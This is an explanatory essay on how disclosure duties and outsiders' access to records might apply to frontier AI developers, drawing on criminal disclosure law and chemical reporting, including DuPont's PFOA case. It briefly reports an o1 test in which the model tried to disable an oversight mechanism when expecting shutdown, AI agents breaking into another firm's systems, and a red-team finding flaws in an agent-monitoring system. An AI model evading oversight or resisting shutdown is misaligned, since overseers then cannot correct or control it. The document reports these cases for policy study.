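# Duties on AI developers to disclose safety findings, and outsiders' access to the records

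## How does a duty to volunteer findings differ from a right to see the records?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, usually learn about the dangers of those models before anyone else because they run the tests, keep the logs and are the first to investigate when something goes wrong. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cited this imbalance as a main reason to ask developers for more openness. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to share some of what they know.

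A duty to volunteer requires the holder of the records to hand over certain information before anyone asks, and the holder decides what qualifies. A right of access lets someone else inspect the records or demand copies, with that person deciding what matters. A safety finding here means anything a developer learns about the dangers of its model, whether from a test, an incident, a log or an internal risk assessment.

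Environmental law includes both a duty to volunteer information and a right to request it. The environmental federation EEB (2025) explains how they work in the *Aarhus Convention* (1998), a treaty on public access to environmental information. Article 4 covers requests from the public, which authorities have to address, and Article 5 covers information that authorities publish of their own accord. A resident who distrusts the official summary of a river's pollution can therefore ask for the measurements behind it. Both articles bind public authorities, though, and a frontier developer is a private company.

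### Five differences

| | Duty to volunteer | Right of access |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The holder of the records | The person with the right |
| Who sees the result | The recipient whom the law names | The person who looked, and others if the terms allow |
| When | When a finding meets the legal test, or on a fixed date | When someone asks, or during an inspection |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the holder | Both sides |
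| How an omission comes to light | By some other route, if at all | By comparing the records with the holder's account of them |

The most important difference is who selects the records. Under a duty to volunteer findings, the holder does, and English commercial litigation shows how much latitude it keeps even when the duty is strict. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, requires each party to disclose its "known adverse documents" whether or not a judge has ordered any disclosure. A document is adverse if it contradicts or materially damages that party's version of events, or supports the opponent's. It is "known" only if the party is actually aware of it without searching further than it already has. A company counts as aware if one person with responsibility for the events or the lawsuit is aware. The duty therefore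 doesn't cover a damaging log that no such person has heard of. To obtain that log, the opponent must request a wider search and show that the search is reasonable and proportionate.

Still, a good argument for letting the holder of the records select what to disclose is that the holder knows where things are. An outsider with wide access can be overwhelmed by the amount of material. In July and August 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents had broken into another firm's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale of the incident forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also could not query the model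 involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Their access was incomplete and depended on the company's consent, so it fell short of a right. The same paper points to stronger forms of access in other industries, such as onsite inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

A duty to volunteer findings can bring them out sooner than a right to see the records, because outsiders can't ask for a record they don't suspect exists. But the developer must first recognise that a finding qualifies. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues compare reports on a fixed schedule with reports that follow a significant change. They think fixed dates are easier to enforce and verify, while reports after a change could be more informative but rely on developers to monitor themselves. They propose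 using both, with a report after each significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a duty to volunteer findings need not be expensive, because companies already produce much of the information for their own operations. That is plausible for copying and sending the information, but less clear for deciding, finding by finding, what qualifies. Access to the records takes time from both the evaluators and the developer's staff, who have to answer questions instead of doing other work. Evaluators may also come across trade secrets unrelated to their task. *Embedded Assessments* suggests supervising them, limiting what they may take away, and requiring cooling-off periods before they can work for a competitor.

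Omissions are easier to detect under a right to see the records than under a duty to volunteer findings. In an American federal lawsuit, a party that withholds a document as legally privileged has to tell the other side and describe the document well enough for them to contest the claim. The committee notes to *Rule 26* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure add that the court, not the holder, ultimately decides whether the privilege applies. The other side can challenge the omission because they know the document exists. Under a duty to volunteer, the holder can decide that a record falls outside the duty without telling anyone, and the omission comes to light later through a leak, a lawsuit or an accident. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty in 1954, although their own research confirmed the harm. Litigation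 was needed to bring out the internal evidence, and it ended in a settlement with the American states in 1998.

### Who receives the finding

A duty to report safety findings differs greatly depending on whether the developer must report to a government agency in confidence, to the people the danger affects, or to the public.

An agency that receives a confidential report can ask questions, warn others or begin enforcement. Researchers, customers and other companies learn nothing from the report unless the agency publishes something or takes some visible step. Reports are kept confidential partly because a detailed account of a weak safeguard is useful to an attacker. People also report more freely when they don't expect to read about themselves, which is the principle behind NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Bommasani and colleagues still conclude that policy should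 often put public disclosure first, since citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms and governments have limited resources.

In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must disclose favourable evidence to the accused, who has a lawyer, a strong motive to read every page, and a judge to complain to. AI safety findings seldom have such a recipient, because the people a model might harm next year do not know who they are. No one in particular is waiting for the findings or would notice if the developer did not disclose them.

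Developers also have a say in which audience gets which information. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that developers use inside their own companies, recommend a general public report and a more detailed private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They accept that companies will decide what goes into each report until the risks of disclosure are clearer. The developer then chooses both what to report and who may read it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI tests, would make the choice of readers visible by having evaluators list which audiences received the results at each stage.

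### What a frontier developer has on file

Five kinds of record come up again and again in this field:

- **Test results.** These cover dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and misbehaviour such as deception. Developers publish a selection.
- **Agent logs.** An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and its log is the step-by-step record of what it did. Developers normally keep these to themselves, apart from excerpts.
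- **Internal risk assessments.** Here the company's staff judge how dangerous a model is and whether the precautions suffice. Some appear in summary. Others go to a regulator in confidence or stay in the building.
- **Incident reviews.** These reconstruct what went wrong and why. Whether the public sees one varies from case to case.
- **System cards.** A system card sets out a model's capabilities, tests and risks at release. It is the one record on this list that a developer writes for publication.

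The public therefore learns most of what it knows about the other four from the system card. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each category it tracks, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other context that was "decisive" in that decision. It may redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise is fairly generous, but OpenAI decides which context was decisive.

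A card can be accurate and still mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the practice of publishing only the results from models with safeguards already in place. Those results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone got around its safeguards. Cards are also tied to model releases, and Charnock and colleagues point out that internal uses not linked to a particular release may go unreported.

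Outside evaluators have not been able to fill in much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that their access depended on the developer's discretion and that they rarely, if ever, received even basic documentation of how a developer had trained and deployed a model. This has begun to change. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

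### Favourable to whom?

Whether evidence is favourable depends on whose case it helps. Evidence favourable to an accused person is adverse to the prosecutor who holds it. Similarly, a test in which a model gives real help with a biological weapon is adverse to the developer and favourable to the public's case for caution.

Some duties to volunteer evidence cover what helps a party's case and others cover what hurts it. The American rule for civil lawsuits covers the helpful evidence, which is the less useful kind to have volunteered. Under *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the federal rules, each party must name witnesses and hand over documents "without awaiting a discovery request", but only those it may use to support its own case. Discovery is the compulsory exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit. The duty used to be wider. The committee note of 2000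 to *Rule 26* explains that parties no longer have to volunteer what they do not intend to use, "whether favorable or unfavorable". A manufacturer sued over a dangerous product therefore has to volunteer the reassuring studies it may use, while its opponent has to ask for the others. The English duty on known adverse documents instead requires parties to volunteer documents they know hurt their case.

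A developer under no duty at all has a motive to behave like the American manufacturer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the worry that developers may disclose selectively to make their systems look good. Developers do sometimes report unflattering findings, though. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported that the model tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time in a test that led it to expect a shutdown.

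A duty to volunteer only adverse findings has two problems, even though developers will advertise good results anyway. First, the developer must judge what every result means before it knows whether to report it, whereas a duty to report all tests of a certain kind depends only on whether the test took place. Second, the duty leaves out clean results, which are also informative. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, cannot be used to calculate failure rates or rank companies, because public disclosures don't show how much the agents were in use when nothing went wrong.

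### Forty tests and one report

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests on a new model, and 6 give worrying results. The developer publishes one of the 6, accurately and in full.

Suppose a second developer runs the same 40 tests, gets one worrying result and publishes it. A third runs a single test, gets a worrying result and publishes that. If the published result is the same in all three cases, readers can infer only that each developer had at least one worrying result. They can't tell that the true share of worrying results is 15% for the first developer, 2.5% for the second and 100% for the third.

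If a developer would publish exactly one worrying result whether it had found one or six, a single published result is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change a reader's estimate of which is true.

A careful reader might object that developers have habits, and that a single report from an honest one tells us something. It does. Say that a developer reports each worrying result independently with probability $q$. The chance of exactly one report is $6q(1-q)^5$ if there were 6 worrying results, and $q$ if there was 1. The ratio of the two is $6(1-q)^5$. For a developer that reports 90% of its worrying results, a lone report counts against the 6-result case by roughly 17,000 to 1. For one that reports 10%, the same lone report favours the 6-result case by about 3.5 to 1. The balance tips at a $q$ of about 30%. So the reader's conclusion rests almost entirely on $q$, and $q$ appears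 nowhere in the report. A well-enforced duty to volunteer is valuable because it pushes $q$ up and gives outsiders grounds to believe that it is high. (Real omissions are not random, of course. A developer that picks the mildest of the 6 misleads the reader further.)

The first developer may not have broken a rule. The other 5 results might fall just short of the legal test for reporting, or might be in a confidential filing. Researchers outside companies can also report selectively. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a research team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Selective reporting can also make models look more dangerous than they are, since a successful new attack on a model makes a better paper than a failed one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that neither academic papers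 on attacks nor developers' safety reports should count as "an unbiased census".

The reader needs an account of all 40 tests to learn that 15% gave worrying results. If the developer adds only that it ran 40 tests, the reader can rule out the third case but still cannot tell the first from the second. If it fully complies with a duty to disclose only adverse findings, the reader gets all 6 worrying results but does not know whether they came from 8 tests or 400.

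An outsider with a right of access does not have to rely on the developer to choose well which findings to disclose. An inspector who draws 10 of the 39 unpublished results at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 5 worrying ones, and an inspector who reads all 39 will find all 5. This assumes that the inspector's list contains every test the developer ran.

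## How has the duty worked for prosecutors?

American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to share favourable evidence with the accused for more than sixty years. This requires them to find, recognise and hand over evidence that weakens their own case. The accused have never had a constitutional right to look through the prosecution's files, so criminal law has the longest record of what happens when the holder of the evidence decides what the other side sees.

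### From Brady to Kyles

The duty comes from a case about a murder during a robbery in Maryland. John Brady admitted taking part but said his companion, Boblit, had done the killing. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after he had been sentenced to death and lost his appeal.

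In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963, text on FindLaw), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds favourable evidence after a request violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, if the evidence is "material either to guilt or to punishment". The rule applies whether the prosecutor acted in good or bad faith. Brady won a new hearing on his sentence but not on his guilt, because Maryland's highest court had found that nothing in Boblit's confession could have reduced Brady's crime below first-degree murder. Justice White wrote separately that he would have left any broad rule on disclosure to legislatures and the bodies that write court rules.

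The *Brady* rule applied when the defence had requested the evidence, so it did little to help a lawyer who didn't know the evidence existed. Linda Agurs had stabbed James Sewell to death in a motel room and claimed self-defence. The prosecution didn't tell her lawyer that Sewell had earlier pleaded guilty to assault and to carrying a deadly weapon. When the prosecutor later argued that he had no duty to disclose the record without a request, the trial judge replied, "How can you request that which you don't know exists."

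In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some evidence is so obviously valuable to the defence that prosecutors must volunteer it, but it ruled against Agurs. The Court held that an omission violates the Constitution only if the missing evidence creates a reasonable doubt about guilt that did not otherwise exist. Prosecutors had not disclosed the criminal record of Sewell, the man Agurs killed. The trial judge thought the record added little, because the jury already knew that Sewell had been carrying two knives, and he had many wounds while Agurs had none.

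Under this approach, the importance of an item depends on everything else in the case. In an example the Court quoted from a law review, one of only two eyewitnesses tells the prosecutor that the defendant is definitely not the culprit. No court would let a conviction stand on the other's word. But if 49 out of 50 eyewitnesses identify the defendant, and the last one, who wasn't wearing his glasses on a misty evening, is unsure, the conviction might stand. The Court kept a test that is easier for defendants to meet when prosecutors used testimony they knew or should have known was false. Courts overturn those convictions if there is any reasonable likelihood that the false testimony affected the jury.

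A year later, in *Weatherford v. Bursey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which an undercover agent had become a surprise witness for the prosecution. The Court ruled that *Brady* had not given defendants a general constitutional right to discovery. Legislatures and court rules may grant such a right, and many do to some extent, but the constitutional duty to volunteer evidence covers only what helps the accused.

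The next major case arose because the defendant could get the records another way. Before his trial on drug and firearms charges, Hughes Bagley asked for details of any "deals, promises or inducements" that the government had offered its witnesses. The government disclosed none. It gave him sworn statements in which its two main witnesses, both private security guards, said that nobody had promised them a reward. But both had signed contracts with a federal agency that would pay them for information if it was satisfied with the results. Each received $300 after the trial. Bagley obtained the contracts more than two years later through requests under the Freedom of Information Act and the Privacy Act. The prosecutor said he had not known about them and would have disclosed them if he had.

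The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bagley* (1985) set the test that still applies. Evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that the trial would have ended differently had the defence received it, meaning one high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. The same test applies whether the defence asked for the particular item, asked in general terms or didn't ask at all. The government had suggested that a test more favourable to the defence might be reasonable after a specific request, because an incomplete answer implies that nothing else exists. Justice Blackmun accepted that such an answer can lead lawyers to drop a line of defence, but he thought appeal judges could allow for this within the single test.

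In *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a defendant's lawyer has no right to search the state's files. George Ritchie, accused of abusing his daughter, wanted to see the records of the state's child protection agency. Pennsylvania's highest court had decided that his lawyer could examine the whole file, but the U.S. Supreme Court had the trial judge read it in private instead, partly because children and neighbours might stop reporting abuse if an accused parent could read what they said. The Court acknowledged that this denied Ritchie the benefit of an "advocate's eye", since a judge may miss what a defence lawyer would notice. In an ordinary case no judge reads the file, and the prosecutor's decision about what to disclose is final unless the defence happens to learn that something is missing.

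*Kyles v. Whitley*, decided in 1995, shows how much favourable evidence a prosecutor can fail to disclose. A gunman killed Dolores Dye outside a New Orleans supermarket in 1984, and an informant known as Beanie led the police to Curtis Kyles. When Kyles's lawyer asked for favourable evidence, the prosecution answered that there was none "of any nature". But the state had statements from six eyewitnesses, several inconsistent statements by Beanie, evidence linking Beanie to another murder, and a list of the cars at the scene that did not include Kyles's. One of its main witnesses had described the killer to police as 5'4" or 5'5" and of medium build. Beanie was 5'5", while Kyles was thin and about six feet tall.

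Kyles's first trial ended without a verdict, and his second ended in a death sentence. A federal appeals court dismissed several pieces of the withheld evidence individually as unimportant. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that courts must instead consider the combined effect of withheld evidence, and it ordered a new trial. The Court also held prosecutors responsible for evidence that the police never passed on, so prosecutors have to find out what others working on the case know. Louisiana had wanted prosecutors excused for evidence they never received, but the Court thought this would leave the police to decide whether a trial was fair.

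The Court returned to the subject in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Richard Glossip was on death row for arranging a murder, and the case against him depended on the testimony of the man who had carried it out. In 2023, Oklahoma released a prosecutor's notes that had been in the state's files for almost two decades. They indicated that she had known this witness was giving the jury a false account of his psychiatric treatment. The Court ordered a new trial under the easier test for false testimony.

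### Deciding before the trial

An appeal judge deciding whether a withheld document would have changed the verdict knows from the trial transcript what the witnesses said, which defence the accused relied on and how the case ended. A prosecutor deciding whether to disclose the document has none of this information. The defence may not have settled on a strategy, and if it has, the prosecutor probably doesn't know what it is.

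The Court saw this problem in *Agurs* but concluded that the same standard must logically apply before and after the trial. If the omission did not make the trial unfair, there was no constitutional violation and so no constitutional duty to disclose. A prosecutor can therefore withhold something plainly helpful to the defence without breaching the duty if the rest of the case is strong enough. The duty is narrowest when the prosecutor is most confident of guilt, and sometimes the withheld evidence would have shown that the prosecutor was mistaken.

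Justice Marshall objected to this in his dissent in *Bagley*. He thought the test encouraged prosecutors to gamble that an item would later turn out not to matter, and that even honest prosecutors would tend to underrate evidence that contradicted their own view of the case. He cited a story from Jon Newman, a judge and former federal prosecutor. In 1967, Newman had asked a large group of state prosecutors to imagine a bank robbery in which several witnesses identified the suspect and one customer said, "This is not the man." He asked whether they would give the defence that customer's name. Newman considered it the clearest possible case for disclosure, but only two people raised their hands. This was four years after *Brady*, and Marshall accepted that prosecutors had become more familiar with the rule since, but he didn't think the pressures on them had changed.

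Marshall proposed separating the decision to disclose evidence from the decision to overturn a conviction. Before trial, prosecutors would have to disclose everything that might reasonably be considered favourable to the accused. After trial, a conviction could still stand if the prosecution proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the failure to disclose had not affected the outcome.

The main argument for the Court's approach is that if every omission counted as an error, however trivial, prosecutors would face an impossible burden and convictions would never be final. Marshall's proposal largely answers this argument, because harmless omissions would not overturn convictions. One could object that prosecutors will then behave much as before if the conviction survives anyway. Marshall replied that people told to hand over all of something behave differently from people told to hand over only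 the part that matters. He also pointed out that courts could discipline prosecutors who persistently broke the rule and that, under his test, the prosecution would have to prove the omission harmless.

In *Kyles*, the Court made a better argument for leaving the test alone. Louisiana had complained that prosecutors can't tell in advance what will become important. The Court answered that even the broadest duty would require judgement, because whether evidence is favourable often depends on the other evidence in the case. A list of parked cars means little until someone claims that the defendant's car was among them. That is true, but while it takes some imagination to see whether a document could help the defence, it is harder to predict whether it would probably change the verdict of a trial that hasn't taken place.

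The Court expected cautious prosecutors to disclose more than the duty required. It repeated the advice from *Agurs* that a prudent prosecutor will resolve doubts in favour of disclosure, and noted that the American Bar Association's professional standards already called for more disclosure than the Constitution did. Both the advice and the standards depend on the prosecutor being cautious, and Marshall had warned in his *Agurs* dissent that the rule gave prosecutors an incentive to conceal evidence in close cases.

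### How often do prosecutors withhold evidence?

Nobody knows. Researchers can count only the omissions that someone eventually discovered, and the two best-known American studies both start from those.

The National Registry of Exonerations' *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020) examined the first 2,400 exonerations in the registry, which date from 1989 to early 2019. An exoneration occurs when the authorities officially clear a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerges. Misconduct by police, prosecutors or other officials contributed to 54% of the false convictions. The most common form was concealing evidence that pointed to innocence, which occurred in 44% of the cases. Among exonerated people who had been sentenced to death, the rate for misconduct of any kind was 72%, according to the registry figure cited in the Death Penalty Information Center's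 *Report Finds Rampant Government Misconduct in Death Row Exonerations* (2020).

Officials concealed evidence in 44% of the exonerations studied, but this does not show how often they do so in all wrongful convictions or in prosecutions generally. Samuel Gross, the study's lead author, acknowledged in an announcement from the UCI School of Social Ecology that the great majority of wrongful convictions never come to light. Those that do may be unusual, so 44% could be too high or too low for wrongful convictions as a whole. If concealment makes a wrongful conviction three times as likely to end in exoneration, because the hidden document is what finally persuades a court, the share among all wrongful convictions would be about 21%. If concealment instead halves the chance of exoneration, because the document usually stays hidden, the share would be about 61%. The study also leaves out guilty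 people whose trials were unfair, since they are not exonerated.

In *Material Indifference*, Ridolfi, Joslyn and Fries (2014) studied federal court decisions on *Brady* claims from a five-year period to see how judges rule once an omission has surfaced. Where the prosecution had withheld favourable information, the defence lost 90% of the time. In another 65 decisions, the prosecution had disclosed favourable information late, mostly during the trial, and the court found a *Brady* violation in only one. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which published the study, has an obvious interest in the subject, but others can check the outcomes of court decisions fairly easily.

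Many of the rulings behind the 90% loss rate may have been correct, because the test allows prosecutors to withhold favourable evidence that would not have changed the result, and perhaps most of this evidence wouldn't have. The sample also doesn't show how common withholding is, because it contains only omissions that somebody discovered and then litigated in federal court. It excludes evidence that was never discovered and probably most omissions in cases that ended in a guilty plea.

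The study is more informative about incentives. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten withheld items comes to light and that the defence wins one in ten of the resulting claims. A prosecutor who withholds evidence favourable to the defence then has a 1% chance of losing the conviction over it. A conscientious prosecutor will disclose the evidence anyway, but so small a risk gives a less scrupulous one little reason to do so.

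### Opening the files

The obvious remedy is to stop letting prosecutors choose what to disclose. North Carolina did this in 2004, after a court overturned the conviction of Alan Gell, who was on death row. Prosecutors had withheld statements by witnesses who reported seeing the victim alive at a time when Gell could not have killed him. The new law gave the defence access, on request, to the complete police and prosecution files. In 2011, the state made it a crime to deliberately withhold material that the law required to be disclosed.

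The best-known example of the defence using such access came soon afterwards. In 2006, a prosecutor in Durham charged three members of Duke University's lacrosse team with rape. The private laboratory's report left out its most important finding, that its tests had found DNA from several unidentified men. The defence had to obtain the underlying data to discover this, and one of the lawyers taught himself enough genetics to work through nearly two thousand pages of it and find the missing results. The state later declared the three men innocent, and the prosecutor was disbarred. Most defendants don't have the money or the lawyers that these three had.

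Texas followed with the Michael Morton Act of 2013. Morton had spent nearly 25 years in prison for his wife's murder before DNA evidence cleared him. His lawyers had never received a transcript in which his mother-in-law told police that the couple's three-year-old son had seen the attack and said his father was not there. Under the Act, prosecutors must give the defence most of the file on request and must volunteer favourable information. Before a trial or guilty plea, both sides must also acknowledge on the record what the prosecution has handed over, so that if a document turns up later, they can check whether the defence received it.

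*The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (Ben Grunwald, 2017) compared large sets of court records from before and after the reforms in both states, and found little evidence that opening the files had affected charging, plea bargaining or sentencing. If defendants had been pleading guilty or accepting long sentences because they couldn't see the weaknesses in the case against them, access to the file should have improved their results.

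Grunwald suggests two reasons why access might achieve less than reformers hope. Defence lawyers with hundreds of clients may not have time to read the files, and police and prosecutors may respond by writing less down. Both reasons apply well beyond criminal law, because a right of access depends on people having time to read the records and on the holder having recorded the information.

His results don't show that the reforms failed. Some Texas prosecutors had already opened their files voluntarily, which would make the law's effect look smaller. Withheld evidence may also be decisive in only a few cases, too few to change a statewide average but important to the people in them. The study measured case outcomes, so it doesn't show whether prosecutors withheld less of the evidence favourable to defendants after the reforms.

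Open files also create disputes about whether they are complete. New York introduced broad automatic disclosure in 2020 and tied it strictly to the deadline for bringing a case to trial. Prosecutors complained that judges were dismissing cases over minor missing documents, and in 2025 the state amended the law to make such dismissals less likely. Defence lawyers warned that this would weaken the incentive to gather everything on time. Both sides had a point, because a penalty heavy enough to make prosecutors search thoroughly will sometimes punish a harmless mistake.

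### England's list of unused material

England took a middle course. The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, as amended in 2003, requires the prosecutor to disclose any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of assisting the accused. This is a much lower bar than the American one and close to what Marshall wanted, because the prosecutor has to judge whether the material could help the accused rather than predict the verdict.

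A police disclosure officer draws up a schedule of relevant material that the prosecution does not intend to use, with a short description of each item. The prosecutor reviews the schedule and decides which items meet the test for disclosure. The defence normally receives the schedule along with the disclosed material, so it knows that the other items exist even though it hasn't read them. Once the accused has set out the defence case in writing, the defence can ask a judge to order disclosure of a particular item. Sensitive material, such as the identity of an informant, goes on a separate schedule that the defence does not see.

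A list solves the problem that the trial judge raised in *Agurs*, because the defence can request specific material. It works only if the officer finds the material, recognises that it is relevant and describes it clearly enough for someone who hasn't seen it. If the entry for a phone gives only its serial number, for example, the defence can't tell anything about the messages on it.

The case of Liam Allan shows how the duty can fail. Allan, a student, stood trial for rape in London in December 2017 after almost two years on bail. The police had a copy of about 40,000 messages from the complainant's phone, and his lawyers had asked for the phone records without success. A few days into the trial, a prosecutor who had just taken over the case obtained the messages and gave them to the defence. Some of them contradicted the allegations, and the case collapsed. The police and the Crown Prosecution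 Service apologised, and prosecutors across the country began checking other rape cases for similar failures.

An officer had searched a very large download and missed these messages, and for most of the case nobody with a different perspective had looked. The messages would have met almost any legal test for disclosure, including the American one, so the test didn't cause the failure. Digital evidence has made such oversights more likely, because a single phone can hold more text than an entire case file did in 1996. Jonathan Fisher, a barrister who reviewed the disclosure system for the British government, left the basic test in place in his March 2025 report and concentrated on how investigators should handle so much material, including by using software.

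English law relies even more heavily on the holder of the records in judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The parties do not automatically exchange documents as they would in an ordinary lawsuit. The public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to give the court a full and accurate account of how it reached its decision, including the facts that hurt its case. Judges can order it to produce particular documents but usually trust it to meet this duty. In *Tweed v Parades Commission* (2006), a Northern Irish case about a restriction on a parade, the House of Lords relaxed this approach a little. Lord Bingham said that even a careful and skilful summary can distort a document, so a public body that relies on an important document should normally produce it.

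This arrangement assumes that public bodies' only stake in a case is getting the law right. The families of the 97 people who died as a result of the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 had good reason to doubt this, because police had altered officers' statements to remove criticism of the force. After a long campaign by the families, the government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in September 2025. The bill proposed a statutory duty of candour for public authorities and officials in inquiries and investigations, with criminal penalties for deliberate or reckless breaches.

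## How has it worked for makers of chemicals, medicines and cars?

A company that reports a danger in its own product may lose sales, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the product. American law nevertheless requires chemical makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain findings without being asked, and drug makers must give the regulator their trial results before selling a medicine. In one well-documented case in each industry, outsiders managed to compare what companies knew with what they had disclosed.

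### Chemicals: section 8(e)

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, partly because manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. *Toxic Substances*, a history by the alumni association of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. Section 8(e) of the Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They don't have to report information they know EPA already has. In its current guidance, EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days.

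The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that a company usually has reasonable support for a conclusion before it reaches one, so it must report while it is still unsure. It should weigh how serious the effect is against how likely it is, giving likelihood less weight the more serious the effect. For cancer and birth defects, the company should presume that people are exposed. It should not consider the chemical's economic benefits.

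On EPA's reading, a company should consider reporting straight away if rats given a chemical develop more tumours than untreated rats. EPA found that some companies first asked whether all the evidence together showed a real risk to people. A company could then dismiss the tumours because other studies had found none. EPA also warned companies against discounting birth defects because the mother animals had been poisoned too, or discounting a toxic effect because the chemical was still in development and they believed nobody was exposed to it.

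These are good scientific questions, but EPA wanted to answer them itself because it can combine reports from many companies, while each company sees only its own studies. The arrangement resembles Justice Marshall's proposal for prosecutors.

Reporting is fairly cheap. EPA expects about 552 submissions a year from 35 companies, at a total cost of $2.8 million. That is 50 hours and roughly $5,100 per submission. These estimates come from its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*, which it prepared to renew its authority to collect the reports. EPA screens every one and publishes whatever the company has not claimed as confidential. Most reports come from large and medium-sized companies, because they do most of the toxicity testing.

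### The audit amnesty

By 1991, several enforcement cases had convinced EPA that companies had studies in their files that they should have reported. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which EPA denied. They also complained that the high penalties made it dangerous to look for old studies. This second complaint had some merit, because the maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day a report was late. A company that found a ten-year-old study would be documenting thousands of days of violations.

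EPA responded with a one-time amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program. Each company that joined agreed to search its files and hand over late studies, paying a penalty of $15,000 for each study that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA gave up any further penalties for those studies.

The cap lowered the penalty per study for companies that disclosed the most. A company with only animal studies reached the $1 million cap at its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that. This is a sensible way to price an amnesty if the aim is to obtain the data, since the companies with the most studies to hand over also have the most to fear from ordinary penalties.

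The programme attracted 123 companies, all of which had settled with EPA by 1996. Accounts of the amnesty commonly put the number of late studies at more than 10,000. EPA's total of 25,222 notices from 1977 to December 2025 combines amnesty submissions with ordinary ones, so it is compatible with that figure but doesn't confirm it. Several companies paid the full $1 million. At the published prices, each of them must have submitted at least 67 late studies, or at least 167 if none involved humans.

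Even in the amnesty, the companies chose what to submit. Each reviewed its own files against EPA's guidance, withheld the studies it judged not reportable and certified that its final report was complete. If EPA later discovered a study that should have been included, it could penalise the company at the ordinary rates, but it had no list of the studies each company had reviewed.

EPA saw the same effect on a smaller scale at Hewlett-Packard, which agreed to audit its facilities after EPA filed a complaint in 1998 over other violations of the Act. The settlement capped its total liability from the audit at $600,000. The audit produced nine substantial-risk reports, and EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that without the cap, each could have led to a million-dollar case. Evidently a company can have reportable findings for years and produce them only when someone makes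 it look and limits its liability for what it finds.

### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA stays in the human body for years. In 1981, DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that the chemical had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger* reports that the company moved female employees out of the areas where it used PFOA and told them to consult doctors before becoming pregnant, but did not tell EPA what the test had found.

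DuPont also tested the local drinking water. By 1987 it understood that the water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's guideline of 1 part per billion, and further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this. It did not report those results to EPA either.

EPA had a chance to discover the blood data in 1997, when it used its powers under the plant's waste permit to request all "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont sent some information but left out the 1981 results. EPA had relied on DuPont to search the files and choose what to send. Hughes Bagley's lawyer had the same problem when he asked the prosecution about deals with its witnesses.

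The findings came out through a private lawsuit, in which Robert Bilott, a lawyer for people who lived near the plant, obtained DuPont's internal documents. In March 2001 he sent EPA a 951-page submission, according to EPA's published exhibit list (EPA 2016). EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont more than three years later, in July 2004. That September, Bilott sent EPA blood test results from twelve local residents, which showed 15.7 to 128 parts per billion of PFOA. The average in the general population was about 5.

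During the negotiations, DuPont gave EPA another 41 boxes of material without conceding that it had to. EPA had already received most of it, but the boxes also held three 1997 studies in which rats had inhaled related chemicals. EPA concluded that DuPont should have reported all three. The public still couldn't learn which chemicals the rats had inhaled, because DuPont claimed that their identities were confidential.

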